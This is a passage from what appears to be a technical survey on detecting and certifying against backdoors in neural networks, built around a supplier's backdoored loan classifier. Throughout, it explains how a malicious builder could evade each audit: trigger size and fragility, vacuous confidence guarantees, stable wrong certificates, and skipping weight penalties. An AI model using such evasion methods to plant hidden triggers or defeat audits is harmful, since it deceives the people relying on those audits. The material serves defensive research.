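*CBD* replaces the proof of absence with a statistical alarm that is sure to go off for some backdoors. The builder may have full control of training. The auditor needs a small set of clean labelled inputs. The detector relies on the fact that a small trigger that tolerates noise leaves a large region of the target class close to ordinary inputs, so random noise should push those inputs into that class unusually often. It works as follows:

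1. Take one input from each of the K classes, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ many times, and record the share of answers that fall in each class.
2. Average these shares over the K inputs. The largest average is the local dominant probability. It is at least 1/K, and it is high if one class dominates.
3. Train N honest networks of the same design on the clean inputs, and compute the same statistic for each.
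4. Raise the alarm if the suspect network's value is higher than nearly all of theirs.

Let s be the resulting threshold, Δ the largest ℓ2 change that the trigger makes to the K inputs, and π the lowest probability, among these inputs, that a triggered input still gets the target class after noise. The alarm is guaranteed if

Δ < σ · (Φ⁻¹(π) − Φ⁻¹(s)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and s = 0.3, for example, the guarantee covers triggers up to size 0.90 if π is 0.9, but only up to 0.39 if π is 0.6.

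*CBD* also bounds the false-positive rate, the probability that an honest network sets off the alarm. The rate depends on which N networks the auditor trained, so the bound is a distribution, Beta(m + l + 1, N − m − l). The auditor discards the m highest values as outliers, and l is α(N − m + 1) rounded down, where α is the significance level. With N = 100, α = 0.05 and nothing discarded, the bound averages 5.9 percent. Discarding the 20 highest values makes the detector more sensitive but raises the average to 24.8 percent. The bound assumes that the auditor's networks, which are trained on less data, tend to have higher values than a supplier's honest networks.

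The experiments included random-pattern triggers with an ℓ2 size of at most 0.75 and a success rate above 90 percent:

| Collection | Backdoors detected | Detection guaranteed | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 100% | 84% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 98% | 98% | 6% |
| TinyImageNet (photographs, more classes) | 72% | 40% | 10% |

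These triggers are small compared with Lorenz and colleagues' white square, whose ℓ2 size is 4. A builder can put a backdoor outside the guaranteed range by making the trigger larger or more fragile. Snoogle's trigger, which uses the exact digits of a loan amount, would probably stop working under noise, so its π would be very low. *CBD* also excludes backdoors with several triggers or target classes.

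Calibrating a detector on honest networks can fail if the supplier trains its network differently from those. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports this problem with a detector that examines weight changes in language models. The detector falsely flagged two of six clean models because they had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the weight changes removed both false alarms.

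Later work in the same line tests samples instead of whole networks. *RPP* (2026) guarantees detection of a sample whose trigger exceeds a minimum size, whereas *CBD*'s guarantee favours small triggers.

### Certifying the training process

Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, certify how a network was trained. Their procedure makes many copies of the training set, adds random noise to each, trains one network per copy and lets the networks vote. If an attacker has added the patterns δ₁, …, δᵣ to r training images, and

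√(‖δ₁‖² + … + ‖δᵣ‖²) < R,

the vote on a given test input is, with high probability, the same as if those patterns had not been in the training data. The radius R depends on the test input and on how clear the vote is.

The attacker in this model can change the data but cannot interfere with the training, whereas a malicious builder can do both. Snoogle could skip the procedure and claim to have followed it, or follow it and then edit the weights. The bank would receive a set of networks and a radius, with no way to check that the radius applies to those networks. The guarantee is useful if the bank buys only the data and trains the networks itself. Even then, R has to be large, because putting the white 4 × 4 square on 600 MNIST images, 1 percent of the training set, gives a left-hand side of √600 · 4, or about 98.

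### A trigger outside the stated class

Take an image that is a strip of six pixels, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and a network that decides whether the strip is bright or dark. The honest score for "bright" is the average of the six pixels minus 0.5. The builder adds the term

b(x) = 10 · ReLU(x₁ − x₆ − 0.9),

which is zero unless the left end is almost white and the right end almost black.

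The auditor checks for patches of two adjacent pixels, and the list T includes a strip with all pixels at 0.1. A patch can raise this strip's average to at most 0.4, by making both pixels white, so the honest score is at most −0.1. No such patch covers both ends, so x₁ − x₆ is at most 0.9 and the added term stays at zero. Therefore no patch in the stated class makes this strip "bright", which proves that none works on every strip in T.

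Setting x₁ to 1 and x₆ to 0 makes the added term 1 and the average at least 1/6, so the score is at least 0.67 whatever the other four pixels are. The trigger works on every strip and changes only two pixels, as many as the patches the auditor ruled out.

For triggers with unusual shapes, Pham and Sun suggest checking a square large enough to contain them. Here the patch would have to cover the whole strip, and even the honest network would fail that check, because a completely white patch makes every strip bright.

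A trigger can also have the right shape but work only on images of one class, for example by turning only 4s into 9s. Its success rate over all digits is then about 10 percent, so the network passes a check at θ = 0.9. Pham and Sun address this by drawing only images of that class. The auditor then needs 90 runs instead of ten to cover every pair of source and target digits. Their method can also handle a trigger that is blended into the image, if the auditor knows the mixing proportion.

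Other triggers are harder to specify. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) defines a trigger as a function from inputs to inputs, and notes that for some of these, such as slight warping of the image, one cannot always name a distance measure under which the change is small. Pham and Sun do not cover triggers that vary freely from one image to the next, because proving that none work would include proving local robustness. The backdoors Goldwasser and colleagues describe can change each input differently, so a proof that no fixed patch works does not rule them out.

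## Verifying properties over the whole input domain

A backdoor that alters each input in its own way escapes a check for fixed patches. But if the alterations are small, then somewhere in the input domain two inputs lie close together and get different classes. An auditor could ask a verifier to prove that there is no such pair:

for all x and y in the domain: d(x, y) ≤ ε ⇒ f(x) = f(y).

Requiring local robustness at every possible input would leave no gaps between certified balls for a builder to exploit, but only a classifier that gives every input the same class can meet this requirement.

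### Why the obvious property fails

A straight line from an input of class A to an input of class B can be divided into steps no longer than ε. Because the class differs between the ends of the line, it must change across at least one step, and the two ends of that step violate the property. In the honest one-dimensional loan network, which approves applicants above 0.5, the inputs 0.499 and 0.501 are such a pair.

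The argument works for any ε if the domain contains the whole line segment between any two of its points, as the cube of all images does. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen make the same claim for other alterations, such as blackening part of an image. That claim has exceptions, since blackening the corner pixels does not affect a network that ignores them, but these exceptions are of little practical use. An auditor therefore learns nothing about the builder from a violation, and a workable definition has to allow for the boundary between classes.

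### Definitions that a network can satisfy

One way is to ignore the classes and limit how far a score can move. For a box-shaped domain Ω and an output j, Fukuda and colleagues require

for all x and y in Ω: ‖x − y‖∞ ≤ ε ⇒ |F_j(x) − F_j(y)| ≤ δ.

A bound on how far the outputs can move suits a network that outputs an interest rate or a steering angle. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen object that it doesn't capture what matters in a classifier, which is that the class stays the same. Still, if no score moves by more than δ, the margin falls by at most 2δ, so every input with a margin above 2δ keeps its class.

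Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen build the margin into the definition. For a class c and a stated kind of alteration, they require

for all x with f(x) = c and a margin of at least δ, and every permitted alteration x′ of x: f(x′) = c.

The aim is then to find the smallest δ for which this holds. In the honest loan network with ε = 0.1, any margin above 0.1 is enough. The altered network has a hidden bump that wrongly approves applicants from about 0.336 to 0.367. An applicant at 0.237 is rejected with a margin of 0.263 but can still be approved by moving 0.1. The smallest δ for rejections is therefore about 0.264, more than twice the honest value, although both local certificates at 0.2 and 0.8 hold. To interpret that number, the auditor would need to know the δ of an honest network, and the scale of the margins differs between networks.

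A targeted version forbids only changes to a particular class. A designer may tolerate a change in the network's label from dog to cat but not from dog to truck. The bank would mainly want to forbid changes from rejection to approval.

A third definition replaces the margin with the softmax confidence, which turns the scores into numbers that add up to 1. If y is the predicted class, the confidence is

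conf(x) = exp(F_y(x)) / Σⱼ exp(F_j(x)).

With two classes, a confidence of 0.9 corresponds to a margin of about 2.2, and 0.99 to about 4.6. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) introduced the following property for a threshold τ:

for all x and y: d(x, y) ≤ ε and conf(x) > τ ⇒ f(x) = f(y).

Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, call this version asymmetric, because only x has to be confident. They propose a weaker, symmetric one:

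for all x and y: d(x, y) ≤ ε and conf(x) > τ and conf(y) > τ ⇒ f(x) = f(y).

Suppose a network is 95 percent confident that a picture shows a dog, and a small change to the picture makes it 60 percent confident that the picture shows a cat. A user who rejects every answer below 80 percent confidence would not act on the second answer.

A network that takes one number x and gives its two classes the scores x and 0 satisfies the symmetric property but not the asymmetric one when τ = 0.75 and ε = 1.5. It is confident only where x is above 1.0986 or below −1.0986. Confident inputs of different classes are therefore at least 2.197 apart, which is more than ε, so the symmetric property holds. The asymmetric property fails because the network is confident at 1.1 but predicts the other class at −0.4, which is 1.5 away.

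### What the exemption for low confidence leaves open

Suppose the bank scales loan amounts between 0 and 100,000 dollars to the range from −1 to 1, and has a proof of the asymmetric property for ε = 0.001, which corresponds to 50 dollars. Snoogle's trick of asking for 20,003 dollars instead of 20,000 then cannot turn a confident rejection into an approval for any applicant, including those nobody tested. Local certificates cannot give the bank that assurance. A trigger of 60 dollars is still possible. Stable errors are also possible, because none of the definitions depends on the right answer.

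In the altered loan network, the wrong approvals have a margin of at most 0.15, or a confidence of 0.54, so a property with τ = 0.8 does not apply to them. The largest margin anywhere in the network is 0.5, or a confidence of 0.62, so the property applies to no input at all and is true only for that reason. Athavale and colleagues acknowledge this risk and call such guarantees vacuous. A builder can deliberately make a guarantee vacuous by multiplying all scores by a small constant, which lowers every confidence without changing any class. An auditor should therefore count how many ordinary inputs exceed τ before relying on the proof.

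Sending every answer with a confidence below τ to a loan officer helps, but the formulas do not cover referral as a third outcome. If τ = 0.8, an applicant whom the network rejects with a confidence of 0.75 is referred to the officer. The symmetric property allows a change of three dollars to turn this referral into an approval with a confidence of 0.99, because one of the two answers has a confidence below τ.

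The asymmetric property forbids that pair, since the approval is confident and has a neighbour in the other class. But Snoogle could still make the network approve unqualified applicants with a confidence of 0.75, so that the officer reviews and rejects them, and then sell the three-dollar change that raises the confidence to 0.99. The property holds because the class is "approve" before and after the change, yet the paying customer gets a loan without review.

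A limit on the change in output prevents this if δ is small enough. Raising the confidence from 0.75 to 0.99 increases the margin between the two scores from 1.1 to 4.6, so at least one score must change by more than 1.7. For a network from an untrusted builder, a bound on the scores may therefore be more useful than either confidence property, even though it was not designed for classifiers.

### Why comparing two runs costs more

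A global robustness check has to reason about two runs of the same network, because the original input is unknown as well as the altered one, whereas a local check fixes the original. Exact verifiers give each ReLU a binary variable for whether it is active, and in the worst case their running time grows exponentially with the number of these variables. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen point out that a second copy of the network doubles the exponent. For a network of 20 ReLU neurons, this raises the number of possible on/off combinations from about a million to about a trillion.

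Verification also gets harder as the input domain grows. Inside a small ball, most neurons stay either active or inactive throughout, so the verifier can drop their variables. Fukuda and colleagues counted the neurons whose state remained undecided in two copies of a network, which had 2,068 neurons in total. On average, 17 were undecided when an eighth of the input coordinates could vary, and 406 when all of them could.

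Approximate verifiers, by contrast, lose precision when they bound the two runs separately. Suppose the value entering a ReLU lies between −1 and 1 in both runs, and the two values differ by at most 0.1. The outputs also differ by at most 0.1, because a ReLU never increases the distance between two values. Bounding the runs separately establishes only that each output lies between 0 and 1, so the verifier has to allow for any difference from −1 to 1. The newer tools avoid this loss by tracking the difference itself through the network.

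### Searching for the worst input

VHAGaR computes the smallest δ in Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's definition. Apart from rounding, this is the largest margin at which the network still fails. The search goes as follows:

1. VHAGaR writes the network down twice, once for x and once for x′, as constraints for a mixed-integer solver, a program that optimises over ordinary numbers and yes-or-no variables together. Further constraints state how x′ may differ from x.
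2. It looks for relations between the two copies. If the alteration blackens one pixel, a first-layer neuron that does not depend on this pixel has the same value in both copies, which can then share a yes-or-no variable. A neuron with a positive weight on the pixel can only fall. VHAGaR carries such equalities and inequalities forward to later layers where it can.
3. It runs a gradient search from many images at once (10,000 in the experiments), drawn from real data and random noise so that their margins vary widely. The search raises the margins while trying to keep an alteration that changes the class. Any success is a real failure of the network, and its margin is a lower bound on the answer.
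4. It gives the solver this bound, together with hints about which neurons were active in nearly all the failures it found.
5. The solver raises the lower bound when it finds a worse failure, and reduces the upper bound as it rules failures out. The user can stop it at any time, and the true value lies between the two.

An auditor who stops early has a proof for all inputs with margins above the upper bound and a concrete failure at the lower bound, but does not know whether inputs with margins between the two can fail.

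With a limit of three hours per problem, VHAGaR's average gap between the two bounds was 1.9, against 154.7 for Marabou, a general verifier that Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen adapted to the task. VHAGaR was also 130.6 times as fast. Scores have no fixed scale, so these gaps are mainly useful for comparing the verifiers. One test measured how confidently a network can classify an image as a 2 and still classify it as a 3 after a 3 × 3 square in the middle is blackened. VHAGaR found the exact answer, while Marabou left a gap of 86.6 and VHAGaR's solver without steps 2 to 4 left a gap of 10.1.

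The networks had between 20 and 2,077 neurons and classified digits, items of clothing or small colour photographs. Besides ℓ∞ changes, VHAGaR handles brightness, contrast, shifts, rotation by a fixed angle, black squares, and patches whose pixels can take any value. Verifying against such patches would cover the white square of Lorenz and colleagues on every possible image with a large enough margin, whereas the patch verifiers check finite lists of images. But the possible images include static, so a single noise image with a large margin can raise δ even if the network behaves well on anything that looks like a digit.

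### Following two runs together

Athavale and colleagues' tool, TwoSafe, is an approximate verifier for the two confidence properties that represents sets of points as zonotopes. A zonotope is the set of points obtained by adding fixed vectors to a centre, with each vector multiplied by its own unknown between −1 and 1. A linear layer maps one zonotope exactly to another. A ReLU whose input can have either sign bends the set, so the verifier encloses the result in a slightly larger zonotope with one more unknown. Unlike plain ranges, zonotopes record when two neurons depend on the same unknown.

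TwoSafe passes three zonotopes through the network, one for the run on x, one for the run on y and one for the difference. The starting point needs some thought. For an input coordinate between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, TwoSafe uses

x = 0.5 + 0.45·e₀ + 0.05·e₁,
y = 0.5 + 0.45·e₀ + 0.05·e₂,
x − y = 0.05·e₁ − 0.05·e₂.

The unknown e₀ sets a common location, and e₁ and e₂ move the two inputs apart. As the unknowns vary, the formulas produce every pair of inputs in the range that are at most 0.1 apart, and no others. Athavale and colleagues checked this in Isabelle, a program for verifying mathematical proofs. Simpler choices fail: the verifier would only compare each input with itself if x and y shared all their unknowns, and the difference would start out as ±1 instead of ±0.1 if they shared none.

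After the last layer, TwoSafe uses a linear solver to check, for each pair of different classes j and k, whether x could get class j and y class k, both with enough confidence. A confidence above τ implies a margin above ln(τ/(1 − τ)), which is a linear condition on the scores. For the asymmetric property, TwoSafe sets the second threshold to 0.5, so the corresponding margin is zero. If no pair of classes is possible, the property holds. If the solver finds a candidate, TwoSafe runs the network on it and stops searching if the violation is real.

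After a false alarm, TwoSafe halves the range of one unknown and repeats the analysis for each half. Halving the range of e₀ gives the overlapping ranges 0 to 0.55 and 0.45 to 1. The overlap contains pairs such as 0.49 and 0.51, which cutting the input range at 0.5 would separate and lose.

Athavale and colleagues tested four networks, allowing two hours for each property. The table gives the lowest confidence threshold τ at which TwoSafe found a proof. They tried no threshold below 0.6.

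| Network's task | Inputs | ReLUs | ε | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting who passes the bar exam | 4 | 7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Sorting particles at CERN | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Recognising activities from body sensors | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| The same | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.9 |

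The 2024 tool had handled at most 15 ReLUs. On the three larger networks, it ran out of time or memory, or reported spurious counterexamples. The claim of a large advance holds only for the confidence properties, because VHAGaR had already handled 2,077 neurons under the margin definition.

Verification time depends heavily on the threshold τ. For ACAS Xu, the asymmetric proof took 182 seconds at τ = 0.99 and 6,742 seconds at τ = 0.7, since a lower threshold exempts fewer inputs. Each asymmetric proof for the activity network took between one and three seconds. An asymmetric proof implies the symmetric property for the same τ and ε, so an auditor can try the stronger asymmetric property first and may save time. At ε = 0.01 and τ = 0.6, TwoSafe found a genuine counterexample to the symmetric property of the activity network. The asymmetric check ran out of memory at these settings, but the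 same pair of inputs also violates the asymmetric property.

The ACAS Xu proof covers only a slice of the domain, because three of the five inputs were confined to intervals less than 0.08 wide on the normalised scale. TwoSafe also found no input in that slice that reaches the required confidence, so the guarantee may be vacuous. It did find such inputs for the other three networks.

The activity network is the largest but among the quickest to verify. Its developers trained it with a penalty on large weights, which is known to make verification easier. A developer who does not want a global audit to succeed can leave out the penalty.

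The radius, ε = 0.001, is only one two-thousandth of each sensor's range, which runs from −1 to 1. A builder can separate a region of normal behaviour from a backdoored one with a strip of low confidence, and the symmetric property still holds if the strip is slightly wider than ε. For the asymmetric property, the strip must be slightly wider than 2ε, with the class boundary in the middle.

### Splitting on differences

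Fukuda and colleagues' SABRE proves the bounded-change property. It starts from the ranges that RaVeN computes for each neuron's value in the two runs and for the difference between those values. If the range for the output difference stays within ±δ, the proof is complete. Otherwise, SABRE runs the network on the pair of inputs suspected of violating the property and splits the problem if the violation is not real.

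SABRE splits on the sign of the difference between a neuron's values in two runs, whereas ordinary branch and bound splits on whether the neuron is active in one run. If the difference between a ReLU's inputs in the two runs can be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.1, RaVeN's linear bounds allow its outputs to differ by up to 0.05 even when the inputs are equal. When SABRE treats positive and negative differences as separate cases, the linear bounds in each case force equal inputs to give equal outputs. In a toy network that Fukuda and colleagues worked through, splitting one neuron in the usual way bounded the network's output difference between −0.15 and 0.15, while splitting on the sign of that neuron's difference narrowed the range to between −0.067 and 0.15.

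Of the many differences it could split on, SABRE picks the one whose split it estimates would tighten the final bound most. The estimates use quantities that it gets from the dual of its linear program with almost no extra computation. It then repeats the procedure on both halves until it has proved the property on every part, found a real violation or run out of time. The method remains incomplete, because the sign of a difference does not determine whether the neuron is active in either run.

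The experiments covered 817 problems, with time limits from seven minutes to two hours. The last two columns include only problems that RaVeN could not settle on its own.

| Collection | Neurons | Problems | RaVeN alone | Added by splitting single neurons | Added by SABRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 305 | 230 | 42 | 12 | 67 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,034 | 156 | 31 | 23 | 54 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 9,518 | 156 | 23 | 6 | 27 |
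| CIFAR-10 | 4,862 | 158 | 10 | 28 | 23 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 6,287 | 117 | 9 | 24 | 33 |

In total, RaVeN settled 115 problems and SABRE settled another 204, leaving 498 open, or 61 percent. With random splits, SABRE settled only 116 beyond RaVeN's total. On CIFAR-10, splitting single neurons worked better than SABRE, mostly at the smallest ε, 1/256, where it settled 16 additional problems and SABRE settled 5. At 3/256, SABRE settled 8 and single-neuron splitting settled 4. Fukuda and colleagues attribute SABRE's poor result at small ε to the large number of undecided neurons in the CIFAR-10 network.

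In the image collections, the domain Ω of a "global" property is only a box around one seed image. The widest box in the MNIST and CIFAR-10 problems extends 12/256, or about 0.047, in each direction, less than half the radius of an ordinary local certificate at 0.1. The property is still stronger than a local certificate in one respect, since it compares any two points in the box, not just each point with the centre. But it covers no more of the input space, and verifying it cannot reveal a backdoor outside the box. Only the ACAS Xu problems use the operating ranges of a real system as their domain.

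### Lipschitz bounds

A Lipschitz bound needs no search over pairs of inputs. For a network with a single score s, it is a number L such that

|s(x) − s(y)| ≤ L · d(x, y) for all x and y.

If the margin at x is m, the score cannot reach zero within a distance of m/L, so the class stays the same up to that radius. (With several classes and a bound L on each score, the margin can shrink twice as fast, and the radius is m/(2L).)

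In the honest one-dimensional loan network, L = 1. The margin is 0.3 at both audited points, 0.2 and 0.8, so the radius is 0.3. The ball around 0.2 covers the line from its left end up to 0.5, and the ball around 0.8 covers it from 0.5 to the right end. Two runs of the network and the value of L therefore determine the class of every applicant except one exactly at 0.5.

The altered network rises steeply at the start of the bump, where the original slope of 1 and the added slope of 10 give L = 11. The margins at 0.2 and 0.8 are unchanged, but the radius falls to 0.3/11, or about 0.027, so the two balls now cover only about 11 percent of the line. With L = 1, the same margins leave no room for the bump, so Snoogle can add it only by raising L, which leaves most of the line uncovered.

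The auditor needs a reliable value for L and can compute one from the weights. A ReLU does not increase distances, and a linear layer stretches ℓ2 distances by at most its largest singular value, so the product of these values across layers is a valid bound for the whole network. However, this bound may be far too high. For the altered loan network, adding up the sizes of the output weights gives 1 + 10 + 20 + 10 = 41 instead of 11, because the sum does not account for the terms partly cancelling. In a deep network the excess multiplies from layer to layer, and the resulting radii can be too small to be useful.

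Lipschitz-bounded networks solve this by design. The builder restricts every layer during training so that it cannot increase distances, which keeps the product of the layer bounds at or below 1. The auditor can check from the finished weights whether each layer obeys the limit. Each certificate then takes one run of the network and one division. The certified accuracy at radius ε is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with a margin above ε·L (or 2ε·L with several classes). The restriction also limits how sharply the network can separate nearby inputs, so it may reduce ordinary accuracy.

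A malicious builder cannot increase the radius by rescaling the scores, because multiplying them all by ten multiplies both the margins and the Lipschitz constant L by ten. The same rescaling can push an input past a softmax threshold, because it raises the highest softmax probability.

A small L does not make the answers right, though. Suppose that the auditor of another network with L = 1 checks the inputs 0 and 1, finds class A at both with a margin of 0.3, and knows that A is the right answer everywhere. The certified balls cover everything below 0.3 and above 0.7. The network could nevertheless have the score

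s(x) = 0.2 − |x − 0.5|,

where a positive score again means class B. Its slope is never steeper than 1, and it gives −0.3 at both audited points. Between 0.3 and 0.7 it is positive, so the network is wrong on two fifths of the line. At 0.5 the wrong answer even has a valid certificate of its own, with a radius of 0.2.

Under a Lipschitz bound L, a network that gives a wrong answer with margin m gives the same wrong answer throughout a ball of radius m/L around that input. If L = 1 and the bank refers every case with a margin below 0.1 to an officer, any error it acts on lies in a wrong region at least 0.2 wide. On the interval from 0 to 1, five well-placed test points would find that region. For images of 784 pixels, a ball of radius 0.1 fills far too little of the input cube for random sampling or a grid to hit it. The bound therefore leaves room for a backdoor whose trigger moves the input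 by more than m/L.

### How large the verified networks are

Athavale and colleagues say local verifiers can handle networks with thousands of neurons. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* puts their limit at roughly ten million parameters. Global verifiers handle much smaller networks. The largest network that TwoSafe verified has 500 ReLUs, or about 284,000 parameters if the ReLUs form a single layer. SABRE solved verification problems on a network of 9,518 neurons, but only in small boxes around individual images.

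Verification over the whole input domain may be enough for a loan classifier with a handful of fields. The ACAS Xu network has five inputs and 300 ReLUs, and a bank could reasonably require its supplier to deliver a network no larger than that. The bank could also ask for a weight penalty or a Lipschitz bound, and run its own checks on the finished network.

Current methods cannot verify deployed language models. Many of these models have billions of parameters, and the largest have hundreds of billions. A model with 100 billion parameters is 10,000 times larger than the survey's limit for local verification and about 350,000 times larger than TwoSafe's largest network. Language models also contain operations other than the linear layers and ReLUs that TwoSafe accepts, such as the products and exponentials in their attention layers. Their inputs are sequences of words, and there is no agreed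 measure of distance that always places sentences with the same meaning close together.

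## Certifying each input while the model is in use

When a network is too large for a proof over the whole input domain, the auditor can still use online certification. As each input x arrives, the system tries to certify it at a fixed radius ε. If it can't, a fallback, such as a loan officer, makes the decision.

An offline audit relies on later inputs resembling the test data, and a builder can break that assumption with a trigger. Online certification does not need this assumption, because each ball is centred on a submitted input. It also does not need labels.

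### Which backdoors the check stops

Suppose the network rejects an honest application x and approves the triggered version x′, which is at most ε away. Then the ball around x′ contains x, which the network classifies differently, so no certificate exists at x′ and the system abstains, even though the bank never sees x.

The check also stops a larger trigger if the triggered input is within ε of an input of another class. In the one-dimensional loan network with the hidden bump, the wrong approvals run from about 0.336 to 0.367. Every applicant in that range is within about 0.015 of a rejected applicant, so at ε = 0.1 the system abstains on all of them, however far the trigger moved them.

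The bump also makes the system abstain more often on other applicants. With the honest network it abstains between 0.4 and 0.6, and with the altered one between 0.236 and 0.6. A bank might notice the difference if it knew the honest network's abstention rate, but Le and Cao's experiment with random seeds suggests it rarely will.

### Radii of right and wrong answers

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*, proposed to use the certificate as a test of whether an answer is right. The robustness radius at x is the largest ε for which the network is locally robust there. They found that correctly classified inputs have much larger radii on average than misclassified ones. In a convolutional MNIST network with an accuracy of 98.62 percent, the averages were 0.0175 and 0.0064 in ℓ∞ distance, though each came from only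 ten images. (These are the radii that an incomplete verifier could prove, so the true ones may be larger.)

The system can therefore refuse every input whose radius is below a threshold. The table gives the percentage refused in each group of 100 inputs. The last two columns cover adversarial examples, from a fast attack and from one that searches for the smallest change that works.

| Threshold | Correctly classified | Misclassified | Fast attack | Smallest-change attack |
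|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 0 | 49 | 62 | 89 |
| 0.010 | 3 | 75 | 95 | 100 |
| 0.014 | 13 | 97 | 100 | 100 |

An attack that looks for the smallest change stops just past the class boundary, which is why the images it produces have such small radii. The method did much worse on a CIFAR-10 network with an accuracy of 73.66 percent. Correctly classified images and images from the fast attack both had an average radius of 0.0017, so no threshold separates them well.

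*RAT* (2025) also found, across several network designs and datasets, that misclassified inputs had smaller radii than correctly classified ones. The radius also outperformed other common confidence measures on many benchmarks. However, the paper's two fast methods only estimate the radius, so they do not produce certificates.

*Understanding ReLU Network Robustness Through Test Set Certification Performance* (Franco, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) tested certification without labels on ten classes of German traffic signs. Requiring a small certified radius removed about 75 percent of the wrong answers and 11 percent of the right ones. In the paper's worked example, right answers fall from 90 to 80 percent of all inputs and wrong answers from 8 to 2 percent. About 2.4 percent of the remaining answers are wrong, and the system abstains on almost a fifth of the inputs.

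They also altered the signs and measured, in effect, how often a random correct answer had a larger certified radius than a random wrong one. Chance would give 50 percent. Their best network reached 87.7 percent on unaltered signs, 77.2 percent on signs rotated by up to 30 degrees, and 54.4 percent on signs shrunk to as little as a tenth of their size. Its accuracy on the shrunken signs was 38.6 percent, so the radius was least informative on the signs that the network misclassified most often.

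### Triggers that lead to a stable error

The networks in these experiments were trained honestly, but a builder who sets the weights can make a wrong answer as stable as a right one.

In the earlier example of a six-pixel strip, the builder adds 10 · ReLU(x₁ − x₆ − 0.9) to the score for "bright". A strip with all its pixels at 0.1 is dark, and the network classifies it correctly. Setting x₁ to 1 and x₆ to 0 raises the score to about 0.73, so the network now predicts "bright". Within a ball of radius ε around this triggered strip, the score can fall by at most about 20.7ε, so it stays positive up to ε = 0.035. A runtime check at ε = 0.03 therefore produces a valid certificate for the wrong answer.

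At ε = 0.1 the system would abstain, but a builder who expects that radius can replace 0.9 with 0.5 in the formula, which gives the triggered strip a radius of about 0.23. This makes the backdoor more likely to be discovered, because more ordinary strips activate it by accident.

Runtime certification thus forces the builder to use a trigger that moves the input across a class boundary and at least ε beyond it. This barely restricts a visible patch, since wrong digits were still certified in Lorenz and colleagues' experiment. More generally, Vo, Haq and colleagues (2026) found in *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates* that a wrong class can receive a valid certificate, so even a large radius does not show that the label is correct.

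Liu and colleagues worried about attackers who look for inputs with large radii. In 25 of their 34 networks, the radii of correctly classified inputs roughly followed a normal distribution, so they suggested also checking whether each new radius fits the distribution of the last fifty or so. They expected attackers to find it hard to produce radii that are both large and normally distributed. But their rule applies this test only to inputs whose radius doesn't exceed a threshold and accepts all others, so a triggered input in a wide stable error is accepted without the test.

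### Unfamiliar inputs

Certificates can also be easy to obtain for inputs that the network was never meant to handle. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function in each. As an input x is multiplied by a growing number α, αx eventually stays in a single region, where each class's score is a straight-line function of α. Unless two classes have the same slope, one class's lead over the others then grows steadily. Franco and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, almost every input has a certificate once it is scaled up far enough. In their illustration, the certified radius grows in proportion to α.

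The honest loan network is the simplest example of the effect. If the system accepts x = 100, perhaps because someone typed an amount in cents, the score and the radius are both 99.5. The bank can prevent this particular error with a range check on each field. Pixel values have fixed limits, and Franco and colleagues acknowledge that the situation in their theorem is unlikely with images.

They nevertheless found the problem in images too. They trained a traffic sign network with outlier exposure, which adds unrelated pictures to the training data so that the network learns to treat them as unfamiliar. They then compared the certified radii of traffic signs with those of CIFAR-10 photographs. A random traffic sign had a larger radius than a random photograph only 18.9 percent of the time, so a rule that accepts inputs with large radii would have favored the photographs. Standard detectors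 of unfamiliar inputs separated the two groups almost perfectly on the same network. With other training methods, the certificates did somewhat better than chance on traffic signs, and on MNIST they sometimes matched the standard detectors.

Franco and colleagues recommend using such a detector alongside the certificates. Many of these detectors use the network's own scores, which a malicious builder controls, so the auditor should build one from independent data. Even then, the detector is unlikely to flag an input that looks ordinary, such as a loan application for 20,003 dollars.

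### Detection without distinction

A certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input that the model classifies differently. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object that the literature often presents it as a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. That description assumes the input is clean, which nobody knows when the model is in use. If an attacker has already altered the input, the nearest differently classified input may be the clean original.

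Cullen and colleagues call this problem "detection without distinction". Clean and attacked inputs can both have certificates, so a user cannot tell from a certificate whether an input has been attacked. They conclude that only the absence of a certificate gives users reliable information to act on.

Abstention is also very poor evidence of fraud, though it is a good reason to have somebody look at the application. If one application in 10,000 carries a trigger, and the system abstains on all of these and on 4 percent of the rest, the loan officer sees about 400 ordinary applications for each attack.

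According to the findings on radii, a certified answer from an honestly trained network is more likely to be right, which seems to contradict Cullen and colleagues. They accept that attacked inputs may tend to have smaller radii, but consider this a rule of thumb with no theoretical backing. Their caution is justified when the builder is untrusted, because the builder of the six-pixel network could choose the radius of the wrong answer.

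Cullen and colleagues also discuss two replies to their position. One is that certificates improve security even if the protection is incomplete. They accept this but expect the word "guarantee" to make users neglect other defences. The other is that certification is still a tool for specialists, who know its limits. They answer that people without that knowledge will also rely on the results, especially as the tools spread. The first reply has some force for a bank that uses certificates only to block small triggers, since those triggers do stop working, but not for a bank that drops its other checks.

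Another kind of runtime check compares inputs with one another. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (2025) describes a monitor that raises an alarm when two similar past inputs received dissimilar outputs. It would catch a customer who applied for 20,000 dollars, was turned down, and was then approved for 20,003. The monitor needs no proof about the network, so it also works on systems too large for a verifier. In the experiments, models trained for robustness still set off a considerable number of alarms. But if a customer submits only the triggered application, the monitor has nothing to compare it with.

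### What abstaining costs

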